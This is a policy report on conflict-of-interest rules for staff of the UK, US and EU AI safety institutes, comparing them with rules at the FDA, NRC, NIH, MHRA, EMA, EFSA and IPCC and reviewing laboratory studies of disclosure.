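# Conflict-of-interest rules for staff of government AI safety institutes

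## What counts as a conflict of interest, and who works at the AI safety institutes

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This report covers the UK's AI Security Institute, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the European Commission's AI Office. Their staff examine models built by a handful of developers, and many of the people able to do that work have worked for those companies. Some may own shares in them or hope to return. Conflict-of-interest rules determine what these people must disclose, which tasks they must leave to colleagues, and which investments they must sell.

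A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could affect, or could reasonably be seen to affect, how someone does a public job. A conflict can exist without any wrongdoing. A tester who owns shares in a developer has one even if they write a fair report on the developer's model. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, which binds British civil servants at every grade, likewise says that the circumstances that give rise to a conflict are in most cases not unethical, but that someone has to resolve it.

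### Interests and conflicts

*Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, defines an interest as anything that may affect a person's judgement, such as a shareholding, an outside role or a friendship. An interest becomes a conflict when it clashes with a particular duty. Shares in a developer are an interest for anyone at a testing body. They plainly create a conflict for the person testing that developer's next model, but probably not for the person who runs the payroll. British managers may therefore decide that a declared interest is relevant to someone's job but creates no conflict.

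The civil service guidance distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- An actual conflict exists where an interest the person already has creates a risk to their judgement. A researcher who owns shares in a developer and is testing its model has one.
- A potential conflict could arise later. The same researcher has one while working on a rival's model, if the developer's own model is due for testing in the spring.
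- A perceived conflict exists where a reasonable person could think that judgement is impaired. A researcher who once worked on the team that built the model, and who has no money or close friends left there, may have only this kind.

Under the civil service guidance, managers must remove an actual conflict, while a potential or perceived one may continue under safeguards. The National Audit Office sees no need to separate actual from perceived conflicts, since both call for declaration and mitigation, and it uses "potential" for an interest that might become a conflict because of the holder's role. NHS England's *Managing conflicts of interest in the NHS* includes a reasonable person test in its basic definition, then divides conflicts into actual and potential. Some officials told the auditors that confusion between these terms made it harder to choose the right mitigation. The auditors'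 approach seems more practical. A line manager often has little beyond the declaration itself to tell an actual conflict from a perceived one, yet under the civil service guidance that judgement decides whether the person must leave the work.

### From declaration to discipline

Conflict-of-interest rules follow much the same steps everywhere: declare, assess, mitigate, publish, update and enforce. Governments differ in who performs each step and where they set the threshold, the value below which staff need not declare a holding or can work on a matter despite it. The British civil service is a convenient example to follow.

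A recruit declares their interests before the department makes a job offer. The declaration covers shareholdings, outside jobs, voluntary roles and previous employment, along with the interests of close family and close friends so far as the recruit can reasonably be expected to know them. The recruit decides what might be relevant, and the UK government asks people to err on the side of caution. The line manager usually assesses the declaration, and should consider how the decision would sound if explained to a judge or a member of the public. A second colleague should check the assessment, and hard cases go to the human resources director or the department's most senior official. This arrangement is weaker in a small technical team, where the manager may have come from the same company as the recruit.

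Mitigation can be as light as telling colleagues about the interest, or closer monitoring. The stronger measures are these:

- Recusal means staying out of a decision or discussion because of an interest in it. It costs little where somebody else can do the task, and a good deal where nobody else has the skill.
- Divestment means selling or giving up a financial interest to remove the conflict, as Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, did with a stake in Anthropic. It ends the financial motive and leaves friendships and loyalties where they were.
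- A waiver is formal permission to take part in a matter despite a declared interest, for instance because the holding is small or the person's expertise is hard to replace.
- A cooling-off period is a time during which someone may not work on a former employer's affairs, or may not take or use a new job in certain ways.

Britain has regulated moves out of government more readily than moves into it. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover the jobs that ministers and officials take after leaving. Nigel Boardman, a lawyer who reviewed the government's use of supply chain finance in 2021, recommended a period in which new civil servants could not deal with or promote their former employer. The civil service guidance that followed in 2022 requires recruits to declare relevant previous jobs but sets no such fixed period.

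Departments publish much less than their staff declare. According to the National Audit Office, they publish the relevant interests of senior civil servants who sit on their boards, but only the outside employment of other senior civil servants. They don't have to publish anything about staff below that rank. An outsider can therefore look up the interests of the people at the top of a department in a register, but usually not those of the researcher who ran a test.

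Declarations also go out of date. British civil servants must report changes as they happen, and senior ones must confirm every year that their entry is still correct, even if they have nothing to declare. Of the 35 public bodies the auditors surveyed, 91% required an annual declaration from senior staff and 40% required one from all staff.

Enforcement is the weakest step. Failure to declare can lead to disciplinary action, but only one body in the survey had used sanctions in the previous 12 months, for two cases of serious misconduct. None of the bodies the auditors spoke to could show that it routinely checked whether staff declarations were complete. Of the six they examined closely, only one could show that it checked whether agreed mitigations had happened. The auditors did not look for undeclared conflicts, so the scarcity of sanctions could equally reflect poor detection or good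 behaviour.

### The three bodies

The UK institute grew out of a meeting in May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let a government task force test their models before release. Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of this Foundation Model Taskforce in June, and in November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for it to evaluate: capabilities that could help criminals or weapons makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe, and is not responsible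 for decisions to release one.

The government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. In July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office as ministers broke up its parent department. The Cabinet Office also writes the civil service guidance on outside interests. The institute's June 2026 advertisement for its next director, *Director AISI*, put the staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI and a former start-up founder, got the job in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

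The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, at the same time as its British counterpart. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

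The US centre's position is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. The centre had stopped publishing its test reports and had no permanent leader. Collin Burns had lost the director's post within days of starting in April, a successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

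The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 and has kept the name. Unlike the British and American bodies, it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models itself. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts under Article 68 of the Act to advise the office.

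### Four groups of people

Different rules bind the people who work for these bodies, depending on how the body engages them.

Employees include permanent staff and people on fixed-term contracts. In Britain, civil service guidance covers both, and people on loan from another organisation must declare their interests before the loan begins. Appointed chairs and advisers usually work part-time and often keep other jobs, so they tend to start with more interests than researchers. Hogarth's declaration falls under a code for board members of public bodies. The UK government's *Non-Executive Board Member declaration of interests process* (2024) sets out a separate procedure for people who sit on departmental boards without running the department.

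Outside experts, such as the members of the EU scientific panel, give advice while a university or other employer remains their main source of income. Contractors sell a service, such as building a test or supplying specialists to run one. The firm may have a conflict as well as the individual, because a firm that tests models for a government may also want developers as customers. British procurement law requires public bodies to prepare a conflicts assessment for the purchases it covers. The National Audit Office's companion guide, also called *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), recommends a single electronic register for office holders, staff and contractors.

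### Why the experts come from the companies

When Britain founded its institute, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, and most of that work took place inside the leading companies. Most people with direct experience of these evaluations had gained it at those companies.

The AI Security Institute's website advertises its staff's experience at AI developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to the website, the technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and the policy and operations teams have backgrounds in Downing Street, national security,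 start-ups and large companies. The website gives no figure for how many technical staff came from developers, so the extent of the overlap below the leadership is unknown.

Higher pay draws people back to AI companies. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty", a phrase that usually means a temporary posting.

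### The ties that matter in AI

Shares are the most valuable and most awkward tie to a developer. Developers pay researchers partly in shares or options that vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves for government generally keeps the vested shares and normally loses the unvested ones. If the company agrees to let the unvested ones continue, part of the tester's wealth depends on the goodwill of the company they are testing. Shares in a private company have no open market, so a holder who wants to divest may need the company's consent or have to wait for a sale that it organises.

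Private shares are also hard to value against a threshold. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times wrote that it could soon be worth $900 billion. That would be about 225 times as much, though each share would have risen less because the company issued new ones. A holding too small to declare one year can be worth more than a civil servant's salary a few years later, even if its owner buys no more shares.

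A staff member's hope of returning to a former employer leaves no record. The British list of declarable interests has a heading for previous employment but none for a job someone hopes to get next, although the final catch-all category could cover it. Exit rules apply when the new job comes, but by then the person may have spent two years testing the future employer's models.

Conflicts from research grants mostly affect outside experts. A developer may give a university laboratory money, computing time or early access to a model. This support pays for students and equipment but adds nothing to the professor's salary, so a form that asks only about personal income will miss it. A conflict from a spouse's job is hard to remove. The tester can step aside from work on the spouse's employer, but no government department can order the spouse to resign, and the household still has a financial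 stake in the spouse's unvested shares.

The remaining tie is philanthropic funding. Donors pay for fellowships, nonprofit salaries and academic posts in AI safety, and a donor may also hold a stake in a developer. Someone whose salary comes from such a donor may own no shares and never have worked in industry. This tie is weaker than ownership, since the donor may well be funding criticism of the companies they have invested in. But a declaration form that covers only the holdings of the individual and their family will not include it.

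These ties all belong to individuals, so a manager can deal with them by moving the person or removing the interest. An institute's dependence on developers for access to their models is a different problem. In 2023 British officials asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dropped the request when the companies refused. TIME reported that the officials chose to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing the access their tests relied on. Irving told the magazine that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid under "a purely voluntary regime". Researchers with no shares and no history in industry work under the same pressure, and recusal would not relieve it. The 2026 job advertisement made managing this pressure part of the director's duties, asking for someone who could secure developers'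 cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust". The AI Office has less need to bargain, because the AI Act allows the Commission to require access to a model.

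## How medicines, food, nuclear and health research agencies wrote their rules before 2023

Medicines regulators faced the AI institutes' staffing problem decades earlier. The people best able to judge a new drug had often worked for its maker, advised it or owned its shares. Most of the older science agencies wrote or tightened their rules after a scandal or a critical audit. In the United States, some of the tighter rules were later relaxed when scientists objected or committees ran short of experts.

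### The US Food and Drug Administration

Henry Welch joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and food safety, in 1938 and became its leading official on antibiotics. From 1952 Welch also edited medical journals for a Manhattan publisher, in return for 7.5% of the net advertising income and a share of other revenue. A congressional subcommittee subpoenaed the records, and Time reported in 1960 that the payments totaled $260,766, all of it derived in some way from the interests Welch regulated.

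The FDA has limited what its staff may own since 1972. An early test, still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employees in regulatory activities* (2012), let an employee in regulatory work keep shares in a company if the regulated activities were an "insignificant" part of its business. The current rule, first issued in 1996, bars FDA employees, their spouses and their minor children from holding a financial interest in a "significantly regulated organization", which the FDA defines as one that makes at least 10% of its sales from products the agency regulates.

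The FDA's ban on holding shares in regulated companies is strictest for staff who must file a financial disclosure report, broadly the senior officials and those whose work involves significant discretion. They can't keep even a small direct shareholding bought on the market. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests applicable to employees of the Food and Drug Administration* allows other employees and their families to hold up to $15,000 in a regulated company, or the government-wide exemption limit if that is higher. Their stake must be less than 1% of the company's equity, and all such holdings together must make up less than half of the family's investments. The agency uses a holding's value on the day the employee acquired it, or on the day they joined the FDA if they already had it, so later growth doesn't count against the cap. This would matter a good deal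 for shares that rose as fast as Anthropic's.

New FDA staff have 30 days to report a prohibited holding and then normally 90 days to sell it. They can defer the capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into US government bonds or a diversified fund. The agency can grant a written exception in exceptional circumstances, but it does not treat inheritance, a gift or marriage as exceptional.

In February 2005, the FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), changed the rule. Its *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005) raised the cap for junior staff from $5,000 to $15,000. HHS also extended the definition to any company whose research could reasonably be expected to lead to a regulated product, because some employees had read the old wording as allowing them to work for a firm that was still doing preliminary research and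 had nothing on sale.

The remaining change loosened the rules and is the most relevant to AI. FDA staff had always been allowed to keep a pension from a former employer in the industry. HHS widened this to "other employee benefits", including shares and options, after the National Academy of Sciences reported that small technology firms commonly paid people this way and that forced sales could deter scientists from public service. Shares that someone bought through a broker while working in the industry do not qualify. An employee who keeps shares under this exception must still stay out of matters that affect the company.

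None of these limits on shares applies to the FDA's outside advisers. Until 1962 the federal conflict laws, mostly written in the nineteenth century for full-time officials, applied equally to part-time ones. Congress then created "special government employees", who work for the government no more than 130 days a year, and gave them lighter restrictions. Staats (1977), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Financial Disclosure System for Special Government Employees*, a report from Congress's audit office, counted 810 of them at the FDA in May 1976. Most had their main jobs at universities and hospitals, and those the FDA paid received an average of $1,558 in 1975. An agency can reassign full-time employees or make them sell their shares, but Staats thought neither remedy suited people who worked for the FDA a few days a year and earned their living elsewhere.

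Until January 1976 the FDA had no formal policy on advisers' conflicts of interest and settled each adviser's case individually. Auditors reviewed 906 files and found missing declarations, late decisions and inconsistent restrictions, which they blamed on the lack of a policy. Officials responsible for keeping advisers out of particular discussions did not always know which ones. The auditors found no actual conflicts of interest, but they were unlikely to find any because they had not compared anyone's holdings with their duties.

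An FDA adviser with a disqualifying interest needs a waiver, which the agency can grant if its need for that person outweighs the risk. These waivers became a political issue in 2005, when an advisory committee backed continued sales of the painkillers Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx and it emerged that ten of the 32 voting members had recently consulted for the manufacturers. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring the FDA to cut its waiver rate every year, to 75% of the 2007 level by 2012. It dropped the requirement in 2012 after complaints that committees could not fill their seats. Separately, the FDA announced in April 2025 that it would, wherever the law allowed, stop employees of regulated companies from serving as official committee members.

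### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has the simplest rule of the group. Covered staff may not own securities of companies on a list that the commission publishes at least once a year. The list includes companies that hold or have applied for a licence to build or run a nuclear power reactor. *Prohibited securities* (1994), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the ban. The commission adopted it after the federal government introduced common standards of conduct and let each agency add its own.

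Covered NRC staff may not hold listed securities "in any amount" (NRC, 2020), including bonds and options as well as shares. The rule also applies to their spouses and minor children. The chairman can waive it for an individual, and employees who have to sell can defer the tax.

The commission's ban depends more on who holds the shares than on how much they hold. According to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*, it applies to all senior employees and to those lower down who have regulatory responsibilities. Most staff below senior rank in the information technology and human resources offices are exempt. The NRC also generally exempts outsiders who serve as special government employees, but not the members of its reactor safety committee or the judges of its licensing board. The FDA exempts the equivalent group from its ban on shares. A nuclear safety expert can presumably give up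 shares in a few dozen utilities more easily than a cardiologist can give up all contact with drug companies.

The NRC's rule is clear, but the agency has not administered it well. *Audit of NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process*, by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, reported that forms were late or missing and that the controls were "unclear and ineffective". The inspector general concluded that this increased the risk of staff breaking the rule, and recommended annual training and clearer responsibilities.

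### The US National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mainly does research, like the AI testing centres in London and Washington. Until 1995 the directors of its institutes could not take consulting fees from companies. Other employees could earn no more than $25,000 a year from outside work, spend no more than 500 hours on it, and not accept company stock as payment. In November 1995 Harold Varmus, then the NIH's director, lifted all these limits in a memo to institute directors, to match newer, looser government-wide standards.

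The memo stayed private until December 2003, when the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Merger* documented hundreds of payments from drug and biotechnology companies to senior NIH scientists. Stephen Katz, the director of the arthritis institute, had received between $476,369 and $616,365 over a decade. Ronald Germain, the deputy director of a major laboratory, had received more than $1.4 million over 11 years. NIH officials had approved the arrangements in advance, and the scientists said the work had not affected their government duties.

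The investigation's most damaging findings concerned recusal, which the NIH enforced through an honour system. Katz had signed a recusal from the affairs of one client, the German drug company Schering AG. In 1999 a patient died in a trial that Katz's institute was running with a Schering AG drug. Katz told the newspaper he had not known at the time that the company made the drug. Richard Eastman, the agency's top diabetes researcher, had also signed a recusal, but he took part in a series of decisions affecting a company that was paying him as a consultant.

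Few outsiders could have spotted any of this, because only 127 of the 2,259 NIH employees who earned more than $102,168 filed a public report of their outside income. Federal staff generally had to file one at that salary, but a 1998 legal opinion had tied the duty to the lowest salary in an employee's pay grade, and the NIH had moved many well-paid scientists into grades that started below the threshold. These scientists instead filed a confidential form, which did not ask how much a company had paid them.

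Congressional investigators then requested payment records from 20 drug firms, which the NIH had not done. They found roughly 100 consulting deals that employees had not properly reported or cleared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NIH to Curb Its Scientists’ Deals With Drug Firms*. This check is cheap, and British departments could use a similar one.

A panel appointed by the new NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, proposed in May 2004 to ban paid consulting for top managers but let many other scientists continue. Members of Congress rejected this as too mild, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Assail NIH Conflict Rules*. In June Zerhouni proposed stricter rules that still let laboratory chiefs consult for up to 400 hours a year and earn up to a quarter of their salary from it. By December the newspaper had counted at least 530 NIH scientists who had received fees, shares or options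 from biomedical companies in the previous five years, a figure the Columbia Journalism Review repeated. One of them, the psychiatric researcher Trey Sunderland, had taken $508,050 from Pfizer while officially collaborating with the company for NIH, and later pleaded guilty to a criminal conflict-of-interest charge.

The interim rule that HHS issued on 3 February 2005 went well beyond Zerhouni's offer. It had two main parts:

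- No NIH employee could work or consult for a drug, biotechnology or medical device company. The same applied to health care providers, insurers, professional associations in the field and research institutions that the NIH funded. Paid teaching, speaking and writing for any of them also had to stop, with exceptions for such things as university courses and peer-reviewed articles.
- Employees who filed a disclosure report could not own shares in drug, biotechnology or device companies, and nor could their spouses and minor children. Everyone else could hold up to $15,000 in each company. Staff had 90 days to sell, or up to 180 with a good reason, such as shares with no public market.

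More than 1,400 comments arrived, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees, and most of those that took a general view were hostile. Scientists asked why a research agency needed a regulator's rules, and why the ban ignored seniority and duties. The final version of HHS's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005), published on 31 August, narrowed the broad ban on shares after less than seven months. The ban now covered only senior employees, meaning the NIH director, the heads of institutes, their deputies and scientific directors, and others with similar authority. Even they could keep up to $15,000 in each company and $50,000 in funds specialising in the sector, as long as these holdings made up less than half of their investments.

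Senior NIH staff must monitor the value of the holdings they keep and sell whatever rises above $15,000. This is stricter than the FDA's method, which fixes the value at the start, and better suited to shares that can multiply in a few years. HHS also kept a wider disclosure rule that required between a third and a half of NIH employees, including all clinical trial investigators, to report their holdings in affected companies.

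HHS conceded much less on outside work. It dropped professional associations from the list and allowed single guest lectures and service on some safety monitoring boards, but it kept the ban on consulting for industry. Commenters had argued that the ban would slow the development of NIH discoveries into treatments. HHS replied that scientists could still work with companies as part of their official duties, without a private fee.

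### The UK medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines in Britain. Its employees are civil servants, so the general guidance on outside interests applies to them, and the agency also has its own conflict policy for staff. A separate policy covers conflicts between different parts of the agency, which the MHRA calls corporate conflicts. The agency's detailed public rules concern its board and outside experts.

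Pressure on the MHRA peaked in 2005. In April, the House of Commons Health Committee described the agency as too close to the industry, partly because staff moved between the two. A week later, a former chair of the agency's main safety committee wrote to a campaigner on the agency's notepaper (MHRA, 2005), explaining how to reconcile that position with a recreational interest in the stock market. The family's stockbroker had been instructed not to deal in pharmaceutical shares. This precaution was sensible, but it depended on the individual.

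The MHRA proposed firmer rules for its advisers. Under a draft code described in BioCentury's *MHRA to change conflict of interest rules*, the chair and members of the main advisory committee could hold no interests in the pharmaceutical industry and would have to confirm this every year. Subcommittee members could keep theirs if they declared them publicly. The MHRA asked for views on two difficult cases, research grants from industry and shares from a previous industry job. Both were still difficult 17 years later, when the UK government's *Code of practice* (2022) listed shareholdings from past employment as an example of a tie that many experts have and that may affect how others see their impartiality.

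Under the MHRA's *COI policy for the Board*, revised in August 2025, board members declare their interests every year, even if they have none, and report changes at the start of each meeting. The minutes record the interest and whether the member took part in the discussion, so an outsider can check whether a recusal happened.

### International and European expert bodies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after a false claim about Himalayan glaciers was found in the panel's 2007 report and questions were raised about its chair's outside roles. The council recommended a policy, and the IPCC adopted one in 2011.

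The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers the panel's leadership, its reports' main authors and review editors, and the professional staff of its technical units. It applies to current interests that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The policy distinguishes conflict of interest from bias, so a scientist with strong opinions about climate policy has no conflict unless they stand to gain. An AI safety institute could use the same distinction, since many of its experts hold firm public views about the dangers of AI. The policy allows an author with a conflict to take part if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict and discloses it.

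The two EU agencies look further into the past. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, has collected declarations from its experts since it opened in 1995 and adopted a formal policy in 2004, according to the EMA's *Handling competing interests*. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food, including pesticides and additives. In May 2012 the European Parliament delayed approval of both agencies' accounts over conflicts of interest, and the chair of EFSA's management board resigned to join a research institute funded by the food industry. In October the EU's Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four agencies it had examined managed conflicts adequately, although the EMA and EFSA had the most developed policies.

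EMA's rules, in force from January 2015, set restrictions according to the kind of interest and how recent it is. A current job in a drug company rules an expert out. Most past interests, such as consultancy or a seat on a company's advisory board, restrict an expert for three years, but less strictly than a current interest would. A former company executive can never work on that company's affairs, and someone who led the development of a medicine at a company can never work on that medicine. Shares have no cooling-off period, on the reasoning that the conflict ends when they are sold.

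EMA's treatment of shares is open to doubt, because selling them does not end a person's loyalty to the company. Its rules on past employment address that loyalty, so the scale works as long as officials apply both parts. EMA consulted on another revision in October and November 2024, a few months after an EU court ruling on a medicines expert's industry ties. The changes included new rules on interests in research organisations and a clearer role for expert witnesses, who can answer a committee's questions on a specialist subject.

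EFSA's 2017 policy set a two-year cooling-off period for experts who had worked for or advised companies in the field that their panel covers, and ruled out investments in businesses affected by EFSA's work. It also capped private funding at 25% of the research budget that an expert manages or benefits from. Few of the other rules cover private research funding. Because the cap is a percentage, the head of a large laboratory can take far more company money than the head of a small one.

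### A ban under strain in 2026

The American bans were publicly tested in 2026 at the top of HHS, the department that wrote two of them. Michael Stuart became its general counsel in October 2025, in charge of the office whose ethics division had handled the NIH rules. Stuart had agreed to sell holdings in 41 companies within 90 days and to buy nothing in a dozen industries, including medicines, food and computer software. In January 2026 Stuart certified that the sales were complete.

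In July, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate. It found no reported sale for ten of the 41 holdings, which Stuart had valued at $183,015 to $550,000 before taking office. It also counted purchases of prohibited assets worth $1.06 million to $2.95 million. These are allegations, and the group acknowledged that Stuart might have sold some of the ten before the appointment. But the federal Office of Government Ethics had already refused to certify one of Stuart's reports, citing "continued non-compliance with ethics agreement". By early June, Stuart had left the post and become a senior adviser in the department.

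HHS ethics officials had noted on several of the transaction reports that Stuart was recused from matters affecting the companies while the holding lasted. In practice, the ban had reverted to a recusal requirement. The case became public because officials at that level must publish their trades. Most of the staff under the FDA and NRC bans file confidential reports or none, so only their own ethics office could see a similar pattern among them.

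### A flat ban or a judgement in each case

HHS chose a flat rule for the NIH largely because its staff could not judge cases individually. To decide whether a scientist could take a fee for a lecture, an ethics officer had to know whether the subject overlapped with the scientist's government work. HHS gave the example of a researcher on the molecular basis of skin cancer who wants to give a paid talk on the causes of leukaemia. Only a trained expert could say how much of the research subject the talk would cover. The Office of Government Ethics had reviewed the agency's files, and its own reviewers generally couldn't tell whether subjects overlapped either. An official in the Cabinet Office would have the same difficulty with a model evaluator who wants to advise a start-up on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

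Assessing shareholdings individually has a different weakness, because the facts keep changing. Under the general federal rules, employees must know what they own and what it is worth, and recognise every matter that could affect it. Mergers, licensing deals and name changes made this hard in biotechnology, and HHS wanted to keep people from accidentally breaking a criminal law. Katz's account of the Schering AG trial describes that kind of ignorance. Flat bans are common elsewhere in the US government for similar reasons. Aviation officials may not own airline shares, and when HHS wrote its rule, staff who managed information systems at the Environmental Protection Agency could not own shares in computer companies.

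NIH scientists had reasonable objections to a flat ban. It prevents a family from investing in a whole industry, including a spouse with no connection to the agency, and it applies to people whose work could not affect any company's share price. Many of the scientists thought that proper enforcement of the old rules would have prevented the scandal. They may have been right, given that those rules included an honour system and a confidential form with no amounts on it. HHS did point out that many had misunderstood the alternative, because even without a ban, officials would still review each person's holdings and could order a sale.

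The argument for individual assessment is much stronger for outside experts. An agency that pays somebody for a few days a year can't expect them to rearrange their finances and career, and the best-qualified people are often those with the most ties. But the FDA's experience before 1976 suggests that assessment without a written policy produces inconsistent results. EMA's scale is a good compromise. Officials classify each interest by type and age, and the classification determines the restriction, so two experts with the same history should face the same restrictions.

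For staff who test AI models, a flat ban on shares in developers looks like the better starting point. The list of developers would be shorter than the NRC's list and much easier to maintain than the FDA's. The exception for employee benefits would be the hard part. The FDA lets recruits keep shares and options that a former employer gave them as pay, which are the holdings a researcher from an AI company is most likely to have. An institute that copied the FDA's rule would stop its staff from buying shares in developers but let them keep the largest stakes. It would then have to rely on recusal or order a sale, as American agencies can when recusal would take away duties central to the job or when nobody else can readily do the work. Both conditions could easily apply in a team with few people able to test a given model, and a manager would have to decide case by case.

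## What studies found about disclosure, exclusion and later employment

An institute that lets recruits keep shares in a former employer must rely on its other safeguards, mainly disclosure and recusal. Researchers have tested parts of these safeguards using laboratory games and regulators' records. Disclosure on its own worked poorly in the laboratory. The evidence on excluding people with financial ties is mixed. The most careful study of later employment found that officials were more lenient towards the firms that went on to hire them.

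### Disclosure in the laboratory

Disclosing a conflict of interest protects people only if they can judge how much it has distorted the advice they get, and correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that people correct too little and that advisers give worse advice after disclosing a conflict. They had 147 Carnegie Mellon University students play a game with six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Before guessing, each estimator read an adviser's written suggestion of the value.

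Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists the payoffs in full. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. The pay fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, and errors above $5 earned nothing. In one group, the advisers were paid on the same scale, so they wanted the guess to be accurate. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, from $1 for an overestimate of at least 50 cents to $5.50 for one of more than $5.

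For the jar that held $15.58, a guess of $18 earned the estimator $3.00 and an adviser with a conflict $3.40. A guess of $21 earned the estimator nothing and the adviser $5.50. In one of the two conflict groups, the advice form carried a notice in large bold type that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. Estimators in the other group did not know this. At the end, the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round.

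| Average per round | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

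Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their errors grew. The changes in pay fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect people to discount their advice (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). The researchers returned to both explanations with further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

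In the jar experiment, nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than an honest guess. An estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could therefore end up less accurate. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, although individual guesses were further out.

Cain's second experiment dealt with this by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses near the campus. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. On average, they suggested about $204,000 when interests matched, $236,137 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $255,394 when they had a disclosed one. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, and in the right direction. But advisers who disclosed a conflict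 exaggerated more in every round, even after both sides had seen how earlier rounds turned out.

Vague warnings may not help. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Others read that the source "may have been trying" to influence them, wording modelled on financial firms' small print. None of the warnings significantly affected the answers.

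Later experiments disagree with one another. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledged that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm in some of them, but replied that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The review is not neutral, because Cain has defended this position since his dissertation. But the point about deliberate lying is a good one, since an expert who is unknowingly biased gives the listener much less evidence of the bias. Cain also cites research showing that many patients accept that conflicts affect doctors in general, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. A manager assessing a close colleague could easily make the same exception.

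These were short games among students, with a few dollars at stake and no careers at risk. They also had no manager who reads the declaration and can take someone off the work, and in a government body that manager matters most. The results apply best where publishing the interest is the only safeguard, as with a note at the end of a report, and the reader has to correct for the bias while knowing less than the writer.

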